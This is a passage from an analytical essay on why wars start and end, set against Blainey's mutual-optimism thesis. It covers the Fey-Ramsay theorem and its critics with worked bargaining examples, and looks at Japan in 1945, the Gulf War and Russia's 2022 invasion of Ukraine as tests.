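Weisiger also found that some governments learn by changing their leaders. New leaders with no political ties to the one who began the war were more likely to take power when the war was going badly, and more likely to end it. This was especially true in autocracies. The leader who started the war may never revise his estimate of relative strength, in which case the war continues until someone who can admit the mistake takes power.

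### Peace after interrupted wars

If fighting ends wars by bringing estimates together, a ceasefire that comes too early should leave the enemies still disagreeing, and they should soon fight again. Werner and Yuen tested this in *Making and Keeping Peace* (2005) and found that ceasefires were significantly more likely to fail when outsiders had pressed the enemies into them. Peace lasted longer after wars with consistent battle results than after wars in which the advantage had gone back and forth. They argued that penalties and monitors will often not be enough to hold back a side that believes it could get better terms by fighting again.

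Outsiders have pushed for talks more often since the Second World War. According to *Words of War*, negotiations during earlier wars were rare, usually followed a clear trend on the battlefield and quickly led to peace. Since 1945 they have been much more common, regardless of how the fighting was going, and have often failed. Talks the warring sides began themselves were much more likely to end the war than talks outsiders arranged.

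Outsiders may step in where peace is already least likely, so ceasefires made under pressure could fail more often even if the pressure does no harm. To address this, Pechenkina (2020), in *Third-Party Pressure for Peace*, compared similar ceasefires with and without outside pressure, from wars between 1914 and 2001. Ceasefires that followed diplomatic pressure tended to break down, economic pressure made no difference in the long run, and military pressure was associated with longer peace. Werner and Yuen's finding therefore seems to hold for diplomatic pressure but not for military pressure. An outsider with troops may change the enemies' relative strength, or at least what they expect from another war.

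In *Reasons for Peace*, Ramos-Mercado concludes from a model and two centuries of wars that policies resembling ceasefires prolong conflicts. In his model, decisive information from the battlefield arrives rarely, and the two sides wear each other down while they wait for it.

Virginia Page Fortna, an American political scientist who studied ceasefires between states after 1945, found that peace was more fragile after a draw than after a clear victory, as Blainey would expect. But she also found that peace lasted longer where the parties had agreed to demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, outside guarantees or joint commissions to handle disputes, even after she accounted for how decisive and costly the war had been. Egypt and Israel, for example, have not fought a war since that of October 1973, although both could claim a success when it ended. The United States and the Soviet Union had pressed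 them to stop fighting while Israeli forces had an Egyptian army surrounded. American aid and a demilitarised Sinai probably did more for the peace that followed than any shared view of who would have won.

### Why losing governments fight on

In Korea the front line had settled near the 38th parallel by the summer of 1951, when armistice talks began. Both commands knew that neither army could expect to conquer the peninsula, but they fought for two more years. For much of that time, their negotiators argued about prisoners of war who did not want to go home. Agreement about military prospects was not enough to end the war.

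The political scientist Dan Reiter explained such cases in his 2009 book *How Wars End*, which examines more than twenty decisions about whether to stop fighting. He accepted that governments learn from combat and adjust their demands, but added that a government may reject any limited settlement if it expects the enemy to break it. The commitment problem can therefore arise during a war as well as before one.

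For example, suppose two enemies agree that the side now winning has an 80 per cent chance of total victory, and that each would lose the equivalent of 10 per cent of the stake by fighting on. The winning side will accept a treaty that gives it at least 70 per cent of the stake, and the losing side will concede up to 90 per cent. But if the winning side thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its enemy will break the treaty, and that it would lose 50 per cent of the stake if that happened, even a treaty giving it 90 per cent is worth only 65 per cent to it, so it prefers to fight on. If the risk of a breach were 10 per cent, a treaty giving it 80 per cent would be worth 75 per cent, and it would make peace, even though both sides' estimates of their relative strength were the same as before.

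Total victory removes the risk that the loser will break the peace, because the winner can annex it, occupy it or replace its government. As Reiter put it when summarising *How Wars End*, the enemy then "wouldn't be able to break a war-ending peace agreement".

A losing side can reason in the same way. The Allies in 1940–42 are one of the cases in *How Wars End*. In late May 1940, with its army retreating to Dunkirk, Britain's war cabinet spent three days discussing whether to approach Mussolini about peace terms. Hitler had broken the Munich agreement within six months of signing it, so ministers had good reason to doubt that he would keep a new promise. They also fought on because they hoped the United States would enter the war.

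Some losing governments make peace even though they distrust the enemy. Finland, another of Reiter's cases, had at least as much reason to distrust Stalin as Britain had to distrust Hitler, but in March 1940 it gave up about a tenth of its territory to end the Winter War. Britain could imagine defeating Germany with American help, but the Finns could not hope to occupy Moscow, so fighting on could not remove the danger that Stalin would break a treaty. The Soviet government also learned from the fighting. After more than two months of heavy losses, it abandoned its plan to install the puppet Finnish government it had set up at the start of the war.

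In *Logics of War*, Weisiger (2013) argued that commitment problems explain many of the longest and most destructive wars. In some, a declining state attacks a rising one, which concludes that no bargain will satisfy the attacker. In others, one side decides that the enemy is aggressive by nature and refuses to accept anything short of unconditional surrender.

Leaders may also keep fighting to protect themselves. The political scientist Hein Goemans pointed out that a leader who expects exile, prison or death after even a modest defeat has little more to lose from a disastrous one. He may therefore prefer a desperate offensive to a poor settlement, even if he estimates the odds correctly. In the spring of 1918 the German army attacked in the west with its last reserves. Its commanders had a sound military reason to attack before more American troops arrived, but they also feared what a compromise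 peace would do to the monarchy and to themselves.

### Japan in 1945

By early 1945 Japan had lost most of its navy, and American bombers could reach its cities. In February the former prime minister Fumimaro Konoe told Emperor Hirohito that defeat was inevitable. Japan fought on for another six months. The army planned to meet an American invasion on the southern island of Kyushu and kill so many of the invaders that the United States would offer better terms.

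The two governments largely agreed about who would win but disagreed about how much the Americans would suffer to win completely. Debs (2024) finds a similar division at the start of the Pacific War. In his model, a strong country hopes that its enemy will not survive the first battle, while a weak country hopes that its enemy lacks the will to keep fighting afterward. Both can be optimistic because they are counting on different things. Debs also argues that an imbalance of strength can cause a war, since the strong side may want to crush its opponent to avoid making concessions later. Blainey, by contrast, expected a clear imbalance to encourage peace.

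In the summer of 1945 Japan's leaders could not agree on what terms to accept. They all wanted to keep the emperor. The army's leaders also wanted to avoid occupation, disarm their own troops and try their own war criminals. The Allies demanded unconditional surrender, partly because they remembered how Germany had recovered after 1918. On 9 August, after the bombing of Hiroshima and the Soviet declaration of war, Japan's six senior leaders split three to three. News of Nagasaki arrived during their debate. Hirohito chose to surrender, and a group of officers then tried to seize the palace to stop the announcement.

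New information still played a part. The atomic bombs suggested that the United States could destroy Japan without landing on Kyushu, and the Soviet attack ended Japan's hope that Moscow would mediate. Both events undermined the plan to make victory bloodier for the United States. But the news persuaded only three of the six leaders to accept the Allies' terms, so the emperor had to use his authority to end the war.

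Blainey's claim about the end of wars best fits limited wars that end in a negotiated settlement, such as the Russo-Japanese War. Many wars end in other ways. According to a count by the newsletter Abroad Review, fighting ended 72 times in the 52 interstate wars between 1946 and 2023, 33 times through diplomacy and 39 times through military victory or because it petered out. A conquered state has to stop fighting, whatever its leaders believe. Enemies who negotiate usually need roughly compatible expectations, but they may also need a treaty they can trust and leaders who can survive signing it.

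Blainey could answer that Japan and the United States still disagreed about their bargaining power in July 1945, since the estimates of strength in his theory include the losses from fighting. That answer is fair, because Japanese plans written before the surrender record the army's hopes for defending Kyushu. It would be fair for Korea only if similar evidence from 1952 showed that each side expected the other to give way first.

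## Can two rational rivals both expect to win? The dispute since 2007

Fearon had argued that military secrets could leave two rational governments with such different estimates of their chances that no settlement would satisfy both. In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), the political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay objected that scholars who reasoned this way had overlooked the fact that each government, on the brink of war, knows the other is willing to fight. A government with a weak army would probably have given way, so this willingness is a sign of strength. Fey and Ramsay argued that two rational governments that took this sign into account could not both still prefer war to a settlement.

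### A bet on two dice

Fey and Ramsay compared the two governments to two gamblers. Alice and Bob each roll a die, look only at their own number, and say whether they want to bet. If both do, each pays a fee of less than a sixth of a unit, and the player with the higher number wins one unit from the other. If they tie, they pay only the fee. If either declines, there is no bet and no fee.

If Alice thinks only about her own number, she will bet on a 4, 5 or 6. A 4 beats three of Bob's six possible numbers and loses to two, which is just enough to cover the fee. If Bob thinks the same way, they will bet in a quarter of all games, each expecting to come out ahead.

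But Bob will agree to bet only if he has at least a 4, and Alice's 4 cannot beat any of those numbers. She should therefore decline with a 4, and so should Bob. A 5 will then meet only a 5 or a 6, so it cannot win either. That leaves both players betting only with a 6, which means paying a fee for a certain tie, so they never bet. A government with an excellent report on its own troops is in Alice's position. If the enemy is also ready to fight, the enemy's report is probably excellent too.

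The gamblers can reason like this because they agree about how dice behave. Game theorists say two sides have a common prior if they would assign the same probabilities to every event before either received private information. Any later disagreement must then come from what each has learned. Fearon assumed a common prior when he argued that rational governments would draw the same conclusion from the same evidence.

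The argument also requires common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if both sides know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two people have a common prior and their estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. Someone who says 70 per cent and hears an equally rational person say 40 learns that the other has evidence for a lower figure, and should take it into account. Economists used similar reasoning to show that two rational people will not trade a risky asset just because they have different information, since each should wonder why the other wants the trade.

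Fearon and others had mentioned Aumann's result, but they applied it to governments whose estimates were common knowledge, which is rare in a crisis. Fey and Ramsay assumed only that the coming war was common knowledge.

### The theorem and its conditions

Fey and Ramsay proved that war cannot occur in any equilibrium, meaning any pair of strategies that neither side could improve on by changing its own, if five conditions hold:

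- The two governments have a common prior and reason correctly from what they learn.
- Both know that war is wasteful. It always costs each side something, while a settlement divides the whole stake between them.
- War needs the consent of both sides. If either chooses to negotiate, there is a settlement.
- Both sides see the war coming, so that it is common knowledge when it happens.
- The terms of the settlement may depend on how strong the two sides really are, but not on what they do during the crisis.

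The proof starts by supposing that war breaks out in some circumstances. Each government can tell when it is in one of them and could negotiate instead, so on average it must expect at least as much from fighting as from settling. But if the stake is worth 100, the two sides' shares of a settlement always add up to 100, while their returns from war add up to 100 minus the costs of fighting. At least one side must therefore do worse on average by fighting, which contradicts the supposition.

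The fourth condition excludes surprise attacks, such as China's in Korea in 1950. China had warned that it would fight if American forces entered North Korea, but it hid its troops, and the Americans thought the warning was a bluff, so they did not expect the attack.

Some forms of bad reasoning do not change the result. Mutual optimism still cannot cause war if leaders recognise good news when it arrives but do not notice when it fails to arrive, or, in many cases, if they ignore unwelcome reports. But in one of Fey and Ramsay's examples, a country is certain to lose in two situations and certain to win in a third. In each losing situation, it thinks it may be in the winning one, so it discounts two different pieces of bad news because of the same hope. It puts its chance of winning at 60 per cent while its enemy puts its own at 57, and they fight if the costs of war are low enough. War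 is also possible if a leader wrongly rules out the true situation, or if the two sides do not have a common prior. Fey and Ramsay claim in the abstract that the result extends to "noncommon priors", but they accept in the text that some differences in priors lead to war.

They also argued that historians should prefer explanations consistent with rational behaviour. For 1914, they quoted Moltke's view that Germany had no alternative to fighting a preventive war while it could still do fairly well in one, which suggests a commitment problem rather than mutual optimism. But the theorem describes what rational governments would do, and Fearon had admitted that he knew of no clear case in which a rival's refusal to back down made a government less confident of victory. If real governments do not draw the inference on which the theorem rests, the fact that rational governments would avoid mutual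 optimism gives historians little reason to reject it as an explanation.

### Peace on one side's terms

In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), Slantchev and Tarar objected mainly to the third condition. In Fey and Ramsay's games, a government that chooses to negotiate stops the war, and its rival has to accept the settlement even if it would do better by fighting. Suppose two equally strong states dispute a stake of 100, a war would cost each of them 25, and negotiation always gives the first state 80 and the second 20. Each state expects 25 from a war, which is half the stake minus the cost of fighting, so the second would rather fight. But the first state chooses to negotiate, and the second has to accept 20. Both governments have complete information in this example, so their beliefs don't explain the peace. In a real crisis, the first state would have to offer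 at least 25 or face an attack.

Fey and Ramsay suggested that if two governments about to fight had a hotline, at least one of them would always call with an offer that the other would accept. Slantchev and Tarar tested this with a model in which a state that is satisfied with the status quo can resume negotiations whenever its rival rejects an offer. The satisfied state never concedes anything, because it can keep what it has by negotiating forever. In an online appendix to their article (2010), they remarked that in such a world the United States could have beaten the insurgents in Iraq by declining to fight them.

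The comparison with gambling has the same weakness. If Alice declines a bet, she keeps her money, but a government that declines to fight an invader may lose its territory. A gambler with a good number also has reason to look weak, so that the other will bet, whereas a government usually wants to look strong, whatever the state of its army. Mobilising troops may therefore be a bluff, and it reveals much less to the enemy than agreeing to a bet would. By the time a government can be sure that its rival means to fight, it may be too late to negotiate.

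Fey and Ramsay wanted mutual optimism to be the only possible cause of war, so they set conditions under which war would occur only if both sides preferred it. They did not present these conditions as a realistic picture of a crisis. The conditions are a reasonable way to isolate one cause, but they exclude most of what governments do in a crisis, such as making demands and threats and risking war to get better terms.

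Slantchev and Tarar showed in the appendix that relaxing the fifth condition slightly makes war possible again. Suppose a government gets 2 more from a settlement if it stands firm and its rival asks to negotiate. If both stand firm, they go to war, and the government ends up 18 worse off than it would with a settlement. It will stand firm as long as it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is below 2 in 20, or 10 per cent. The risk of war depends on how much the government gains by standing firm. If it gained only 0.2 more, the limit would be about 1 per cent. The theorem is therefore less fragile than Slantchev and Tarar implied when they wrote that an arbitrarily small difference makes it break down.

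### A gamble for better terms

Slantchev and Tarar thought the usual bargaining models already explained how mutual optimism leads to war. In the simplest version of these models, state S is satisfied with the status quo, state D is not, and only D knows how strong D is. S makes one offer, and D either accepts it or goes to war.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the stake is 100, a war would cost each side 10, and D has a 70 per cent chance of winning if it is strong and a 40 per cent chance if it is weak. A strong D will accept 60 or more, and a weak D will accept 30 or more. If S offers 60, D always accepts and S keeps 40. If S offers 30, a weak D accepts and S keeps 70, but a strong D fights, and the war is worth only 20 to S. When S thinks the two are equally likely, offering 30 is worth 45 on average, which is more than 40, so S makes the low offer and war follows half the time. S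 offers 60 only if it thinks D is more than 60 per cent likely to be strong.

If S thinks D is equally likely to be weak or strong, it puts D's chance of winning at 55 per cent, halfway between 40 and 70. A strong D knows that its chance is 70 per cent. The two estimates differ by 15 points, which is less than the combined costs of 20, so by the rule that follows from Fearon's model the disagreement is too small to rule out a settlement. Both sides would prefer any division that gives D between 60 and 65 per cent to a war. They fight because S is unsure of D's strength and gambles that D will accept less. Blainey made the broader claim that governments fought because their estimates were too far apart for any treaty to satisfy both.

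The table shows what happens as S becomes less confident. The third column adds S's estimate of its chance of winning to a strong D's estimate of its own. Unless the total is above 120 per cent, there is a settlement that both would prefer to war.

| How likely S thinks it is that D is strong | S's estimate of D's chance of winning | Total of the two sides' estimates if D is strong | S's offer to D | Chance of war |
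|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46% | 124% | 30 | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 115% | 30 | 50% |
| 70% | 61% | 109% | 60 | None |

If S judges the odds correctly, war is more likely in the second row than in the first, even though S is less optimistic there. S makes the same low offer in both rows but faces a strong D more often in the second. The two sides' estimates conflict too much for any settlement only in the first row, and only when D is strong.

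Two governments can fight even when they agree about their relative strength, if one is wrong about what the other believes. Suppose S and D both think D has a 50 per cent chance of winning, so D will accept 40. But S is 80 per cent sure that D puts its chance at 40 per cent and would accept 30. Offering 30 is worth 64 to S on average, compared with 60 for offering 40, so S offers 30 and D attacks.

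Fey and Ramsay had already objected to models of this kind. Once D rejects the low offer, S knows that D is strong, and S would raise its offer to 60 if the game did not end there. S is no longer optimistic when the war begins, so in their view mutual optimism does not cause the war.

Slantchev and Tarar replied with an example in which D's chance of winning is 25, 50 or 75 per cent. S begins with an offer that only the weakest D would accept. If D refuses, S learns that D's chance is at least 50 per cent, but may still think 50 per cent likely enough to make another offer that the strongest D would refuse. They conceded that after enough refusals S would want to make an offer that any D would accept, but argued that real crises have deadlines. In 1904 Japan broke off negotiations with Russia two days before attacking Port Arthur, which left the Russians little time to improve their terms.

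### Wars that one side can start

Fey and Ramsay replied in a working paper, *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), that Slantchev and Tarar's model does not contain mutual optimism, because only S is uncertain and D knows its chances. Slantchev and Tarar had also defined S as optimistic whenever S thinks D is weak enough for S to risk making the low offer. This definition makes an optimistic S necessary for war in the model, so the model does not prove that link.

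The numerical example makes this second criticism convincing. At even odds S counts as optimistic, even though it puts its own chance of winning at only 45 per cent and would prefer some settlements to war. Fey and Ramsay preferred to say that mutual optimism exists in a bargaining game when what the two sides expect from a war adds up to more than the whole stake, which is the same as Fearon's rule.

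Their other criticism is weaker. They showed that if D is even slightly uncertain about S, a weak D will sometimes fight too. But the probability that a weak D fights approaches zero as D's uncertainty does, so Slantchev and Tarar's result is still a good approximation when D is nearly certain about S.

Fey and Ramsay also dropped the condition that war needs the consent of both sides. They compared mutual optimism to two graduate students both being in their shared office. The light is on when both are in, but that doesn't mean it takes two students to turn it on, because it is also on when only one is there. Fey and Ramsay (2019) illustrated the point in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* with two states that may each have a new weapon. A type A state can attack with the weapon, type B can only defend against it, and type C can do neither. The three types are equally likely,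 and each state knows only its own type.

| Chance of winning | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 50% | 30% | 90% | 57% |
| Type B | 70% | 50% | 50% | 57% |
| Type C | 10% | 50% | 50% | 37% |

Either state can start a war, and if neither does, they divide the stake equally. Suppose a war costs each of them 5 per cent of the stake. Types A and B then both expect to do better by fighting, if they consider only the averages. But in equilibrium only type A attacks. Type B's apparent advantage comes entirely from fighting type A, which will attack whatever the other state does. A type B state's decision therefore matters only if its rival is B or C, and against those it has no advantage.

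The two states can be matched in nine equally likely ways. War occurs in five of them and both states are optimistic in four, but war and mutual optimism occur together in only three. When A meets C, they fight even though C expects to do badly. When B meets B, both are optimistic but there is no war. Fey and Ramsay proved that in every game of this kind, if war ever occurs, it sometimes occurs without mutual optimism. They also proved that there is some risk of war whenever even one type of one state is optimistic, at least if governments do not choose their actions at random.

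In a second example, war occurs eight times out of nine although neither state is ever optimistic. Each state attacks because it expects its rival either to attack too or to be vulnerable, in which case attacking is advantageous. This is less convincing as an account of real wars, because the same game has another equilibrium in which neither state attacks, and governments pessimistic about war would have good reason to look for it.

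These results also depend on settlement terms that the states cannot change. Blainey would have expected a state that knew it was weaker to offer more than half. In the first example, a type C state that knew it faced type A would rather give up 85 per cent of the stake than fight, since war would be worth only 5 to it. A state can be optimistic about an equal division without being optimistic about every possible division, and Blainey's argument concerns the second kind of optimism.

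### Why no form of negotiation can guarantee peace

Bargaining models of war differ in who makes the offers and who can start a war, and a conclusion drawn from one model often fails in another. Fey and Ramsay therefore also looked for results that hold under any rules. *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, which appeared in the same journal issue as Slantchev and Tarar's reply, covers every form of bargaining, including mediation, in which agreements are voluntary. This means a government can reject any settlement that would leave it worse off than it expects to be after a war.

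They found that what governments are uncertain about matters a great deal. If rival governments know each side's odds of winning a war but not each other's costs of fighting, they can always keep the peace by dividing the stake according to those odds. When both know that one side has a 60 per cent chance of winning, a 60-40 division is better than war for both, however low their costs are.

Uncertainty about strength is more dangerous. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, and each is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong state beats a weak one 90 per cent of the time, and well-matched states have even chances. A strong state that does not know its rival's type therefore has a 70 per cent chance of winning. If war leaves each side 5 worse off whatever the outcome, the strong state expects 65 from fighting. If negotiation always ended in peace, a strong state could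 not get more on average than a weak one, because the weak state could copy everything the strong one did. The two states' averages would have to add up to 100, but each, if strong, would insist on at least 65, which makes 130. So no form of negotiation can always avoid war between them.

If a war cost each side 20 instead, a strong state would expect only 50 from it, and an equal division would always keep the peace. Fey and Ramsay proved more generally that when costs are low enough, uncertainty about strength creates some risk of war under any rules. A third country or an international organisation can remove the risk by adding enough money to the stake to satisfy both sides.

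This comes closer to Blainey than anything else in the dispute. Peace cannot be guaranteed in the example because both states might be strong, and each would then expect to win. The result is compatible with the 2007 theorem because agreements in the example are voluntary, as Slantchev and Tarar thought they should be. But a strong state may also have to fight a weak one that is pretending to be strong.

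### Leaders who do not draw the inference

By this point the two pairs of scholars disagreed less about the mathematics than about what to call mutual optimism. Both accepted that two governments with a common prior cannot knowingly choose a war that either could have prevented on acceptable terms, and that private information can lead to war while governments bargain. Fey and Ramsay thought such wars had a cause other than mutual optimism, whereas Slantchev and Tarar thought optimism caused war through this risky bargaining.

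Blainey's own account was about moods and delusions, and the theorem does not apply to it. In Slantchev and Tarar's description of such an account, a leader is convinced that his army is superior and that his opponent cannot see it. When she prepares to fight, he takes this as further proof that she cannot see it, and he is quite willing to fight to prove her wrong. If she thinks the same of him, neither learns anything from the other's willingness to fight. In the dice game, each player would believe that the other's die was loaded to lose, and the other's agreement to bet would not change either player's mind.

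Even one overconfident government can turn a peaceful bargain into a war. In the example of S and D, suppose D is 70 per cent likely to be strong. If S knew this, it would offer 60 and there would be no war. If contempt for D's army leads S to put the probability at 40 per cent, it will offer 30, and war will follow 70 per cent of the time.

Leaders can make this kind of mistake without being arrogant. Serena (2019), in *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism*, examined governments that know how strong their rivals might be and how often they would win, but fail to connect the two. In his simplest case, each state is equally likely to own 100 or nothing, and the winner of a war takes everything both own, minus the costs of fighting. Suppose a rich state beats a poor one 80 per cent of the time and winning costs 40. A poor state has a 20 per cent chance against a rich rival and an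 even chance against a poor one, or 35 per cent on average. The average prize is 50, or 10 after costs, so a naive leader of a poor state expects to gain 35 per cent of 10, or 3.5, by fighting.

The correct figure is a loss of 4, because the only rival worth defeating is the one the poor state is least likely to beat, and defeating another poor state would bring only the cost of the war. Serena proved that this mistake always makes a state overestimate the value of war, as long as stronger rivals are both harder to beat and more rewarding to defeat. He did not show that two governments making this mistake would fight, and in this example a rich state would still prefer peace.

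Alastair Smith and Allan Stam showed in 2004 that war can result from different prior beliefs. Fey and Ramsay proved in 2007 that any game between governments that process information badly has an equivalent game between rational governments with different prior beliefs, and vice versa. A historian therefore cannot tell from the outbreak of a war alone whether its leaders misread the evidence or started from different assumptions about how wars are won.

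## Recent wars as tests: the Gulf, Ukraine, and India and Pakistan

A historian choosing between those explanations needs to know what leaders said in private before the fighting, but for recent wars such records are usually still secret. The Gulf War of 1990–91 is an exception because Saddam Hussein taped many of his meetings with his advisers, and American forces captured the tapes when they invaded Iraq in 2003. For Ukraine and the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan, the evidence is mostly war plans, leaks and public statements.

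### What Iraq expected in 1990

Iraq's eight-year war with Iran ended in 1988, leaving Iraq with a large, experienced army and heavy debts to Kuwait and other neighbours. Saddam thought Kuwait should forgive the debt, and accused it of keeping oil prices low and taking too much oil from the Rumaila field on the border. On 2 August 1990 his army occupied Kuwait. The United States assembled a coalition to drive it out, began bombing Iraq on 17 January 1991, and attacked on the ground on 24 February. Four days later Iraq had lost Kuwait and much of its army.

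Sharon (1996), then a major in the United States Army, set out to prove in *The Merchants of Mesopotamia and the Causes of the Persian Gulf War* that Blainey's theory explains the Gulf War. Sharon examined Blainey's seven influences and found that all except the state of the economy had encouraged Saddam. Saddam thought his army dominated the region, expected the Soviet Union to restrain the Americans, and doubted that the American public would support a war. President George H. W. Bush had an army that had rebuilt itself since Vietnam, and he won over allies and Congress before using it. Sharon concluded that Saddam had overvalued his bargaining power, much as a government overvalues its currency.

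Much of this is inference. Sharon supposed, for instance, that Saddam thought Iraqis were united because his government was so repressive. The most direct evidence in the monograph is a remark Saddam made to the American ambassador, April Glaspie, about a week before the invasion. He told her that the United States could not accept heavy casualties in a fight for Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. In the Iraqi transcript, he put the limit at 10,000 dead in one battle. But if he wanted to keep the Americans out, he had good reason to say this whether or not he believed it.

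The captured tapes are better evidence, and on this point they support Sharon. *The Mother of All Battles* (2008), Kevin Woods's history of the war from the Iraqi side, describes Saddam talking about American casualties in much the same way to his own advisers. Woods also found that Saddam had planned the invasion with so few people that the army's chief of staff learned of it only after it had begun, which meant that the officers best able to question Saddam's estimate had no chance to do so.

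The tapes complicate Sharon's account in another way. Hal Brands and David Palkki used them for a 2012 article and found that Saddam had believed for years that the United States was conspiring against him, and that he came to see Kuwait's oil policy as part of the plot. If he expected his enemies to go on weakening Iraq, he had a reason to act while it was still strong. That motive is closer to Fearon's commitment problem than to overconfidence.

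### Why American strength did not deter Saddam

Blainey thought that peace was more likely when one side was clearly stronger. In 1990 Iraq was far stronger than Kuwait and far weaker than the United States.

By Blainey's reasoning, Kuwait should have given way to Iraq. Sharon notes that the Kuwaitis took the quarrel much less seriously than the Iraqis did in the weeks before the invasion. Many Arab and American officials thought Saddam was bluffing to get money. Everyone could see how strong Iraq was, but the Kuwaitis could not tell from its strength whether it would attack.

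Saddam made a similar mistake about the United States. He could expect to gain from invading Kuwait if he thought the Americans would probably stay away, even if he was certain of losing to them once they came. Suppose that keeping Kuwait was worth 100 to him, and that losing it to an American army would leave him 50 worse off than if he had never invaded. He would then gain on average by invading as long as he put the chance of American intervention below two in three. Glaspie told him that her government took no position on regional conflicts. Days earlier, Washington had sent forces to the United Arab Emirates and warned Iraq about its build-up near Kuwait. Sharon calls these signals mixed, and a leader who hoped the Americans would stay away could give more weight to what Glaspie said.

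By January 1991 the United States had about half a million troops in the region and the United Nations had set a deadline for Saddam to leave Kuwait, so doubt about whether the Americans would come cannot explain why he was still there. He was now relying on the losses his army could inflict, and many Americans feared the same losses. The Center for Defense Information, a research group in Washington, forecast 45,000 American casualties, including 10,000 deaths. The Senate authorised the war by only 52 votes to 47. John Mearsheimer was among the minority who predicted a quick victory with fewer than 1,000 American deaths. About 150 Americans died in battle, well below even his upper limit, and some of those deaths were from friendly fire.

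Both sides overrated the Iraqi army, so their views of the coming battle were closer than its result suggests. This shared mistake should have made a settlement easier because it led Washington to expect greater losses, whereas in 1914 the shared belief in a short war had led governments to expect smaller ones. Washington and Baghdad disagreed about how many deaths the Americans would accept before giving up. Sharon's conclusion therefore holds only if relative strength means more than a count of tanks and includes the will to bear losses, as Blainey's bargaining power does.

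Academic measures of power also failed to predict the scale and speed of the coalition's victory, according to an essay in The American Interest. The essay cites Ivan Arreguín-Toft's study of 196 wars, in which the side with the stronger military and larger population won only 71 per cent of the time. When the weaker side used guerrilla warfare or other unconventional methods against a conventional army, it won almost 64 per cent of the time. Saddam had some reason to think that a weak state could outlast a strong one, but he fought a conventional war, with tanks in open desert.

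### What Saddam learned from losing

The ground war ended because Bush stopped it. Iraq accepted the coalition's terms, but five years later Sharon thought it was still unclear whether Saddam had a humbler opinion of his own power.

The tapes suggest that he did not, or at least not in the way Blainey would expect. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq had won, because it had stood up to about thirty countries and his government had survived. He took Bush's decision to stop as a sign that the Americans were unwilling to endure more fighting. According to Sharon, he had also claimed victory over Iran in 1988, after a war that neither side appeared to win. He had started that war because he thought the shah's fall had weakened Iran's army, as in Blainey's death-watch wars.

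Even so, Saddam's behaviour changed. When he moved troops towards Kuwait again in October 1994, the United States rushed forces to the area and he withdrew within days. He had evidently learned from his defeat in 1991 that the Americans would fight for Kuwait, so the two sides now agreed about that possible war. They still disagreed about a war to remove him, and in early 2003 he doubted that the Americans would march on Baghdad. The twelve years between the two wars are also poor evidence that a decisive victory brings peace, because American and British aircraft patrolled much of Iraq throughout and repeatedly bombed it.

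### Ukraine: a plan for ten days

Russia invaded Ukraine from several directions on 24 February 2022. In a report for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research body, Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, Jack Watling and colleagues found that the Russians had allowed ten days for the invasion and expected to be ready to annex the country by August. Other evidence also suggests that Russia expected a quick victory. The columns heading for Kyiv included riot police, who would be useful only after the city had been captured. On the third day, the state news agency RIA Novosti published an article celebrating Ukraine's return to Russia, then quickly removed it.

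In *Long war*, Dobell (2024) says Russia blundered in thinking it could invade and occupy Ukraine in weeks. Lehmann sees the same expectation in Putin's name for the war, a "special military operation". The name is weaker evidence than the riot police, because Putin would have wanted Russians to expect a short war whatever he expected himself.

Many Western officials shared the Russian estimate. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly told members of Congress in early February that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. American intelligence had identified Russia's intentions accurately but misjudged how the two armies would fight. Since neutral observers and even Ukraine's supporters expected the country to collapse, Putin's confidence cannot have come only from flatterers or Russian nationalism.

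The Ukrainian government's expectations are harder to establish. President Volodymyr Zelensky played down the danger in January and asked Western leaders not to spread panic. His generals expected the main attack in the east, and according to Zabrodskyi and colleagues, the Russians at first outnumbered the defenders north of Kyiv by about twelve to one. Ukraine's leaders seem to have doubted that Russia would launch a full invasion, which is different from expecting to defeat one. But they chose to resist once it began, and in a poll by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology that month, more than half of Ukrainians had said they would too.

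Putin's confidence probably affected what he would accept. Reuters reported in September 2022 that his envoy Dmitry Kozak had obtained a provisional promise from Kyiv, around the time the war began, that Ukraine would stay out of NATO. According to the report, which the Kremlin denied, Putin turned it down because he had decided to take territory as well. If the report is true, it supports Blainey's theory because it connects an expectation of easy victory with the refusal of a bargain. Putin may also have feared that Ukraine would become harder to control if he waited, since its army was improving and its ties with the West were growing closer.

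### Blainey's fourth edition and its reviewers

In his new preface, as quoted by Ned K., Blainey repeats his claim that "most nations entered wars with an unjustified degree of optimism" and adds that each of the opposing leaders expected victory. The description of the 2025 edition for booksellers goes further and presents the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East as support for the theory. The war in Ukraine better fits the broader version of the thesis, in which one side expects to win and the other only to avoid defeat, because there is strong evidence that Putin expected to win but little that Zelensky did in February 2022.

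Bloggers applied the theory to Ukraine long before Blainey did. A post on Jane Takes On History, published on 1 March 2022, went through the seven influences and suggested that Putin had counted on Ukrainians not fully supporting their leaders. It also called the response of Ukraine and NATO surprising. Its author could not yet know how the war would go, so the post is less vulnerable to hindsight than most such exercises. However, it offered no documents as evidence.

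Of the new edition's reviewers, Lehmann discussed Ukraine most. He called Putin's hopes a classic example of unjustified optimism, but disagreed with Blainey's refusal to blame one nation for a war. He thought such even-handedness was more appropriate to Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. Paul Monk, who reviewed the book for Rationale, admired its clear reasoning but did not discuss Ukraine.

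Lehmann also used the book's 49 conclusions to judge the risk of a wider war. Blainey finds that wars between two nations usually stay confined when they take place on the fringes of world power, and that a general war usually begins as a war between two nations. Lehmann was worried because Ukraine, Gaza and Taiwan all lie near the centre of world power. He took comfort in the idea that leaders who cannot calculate their chances of success will probably do nothing. But uncertainty restrains leaders only if they notice it, and Putin invaded Ukraine even though his chances were very hard to calculate. Blainey himself is more tentative. Harvey's *Politicians could learn a thing or two from listening to Australian historian* reports an interview in which he said he was inclined to think that these wars were not the prelude to a third world war, but that one could not be sure.

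### Why the estimates did not come together

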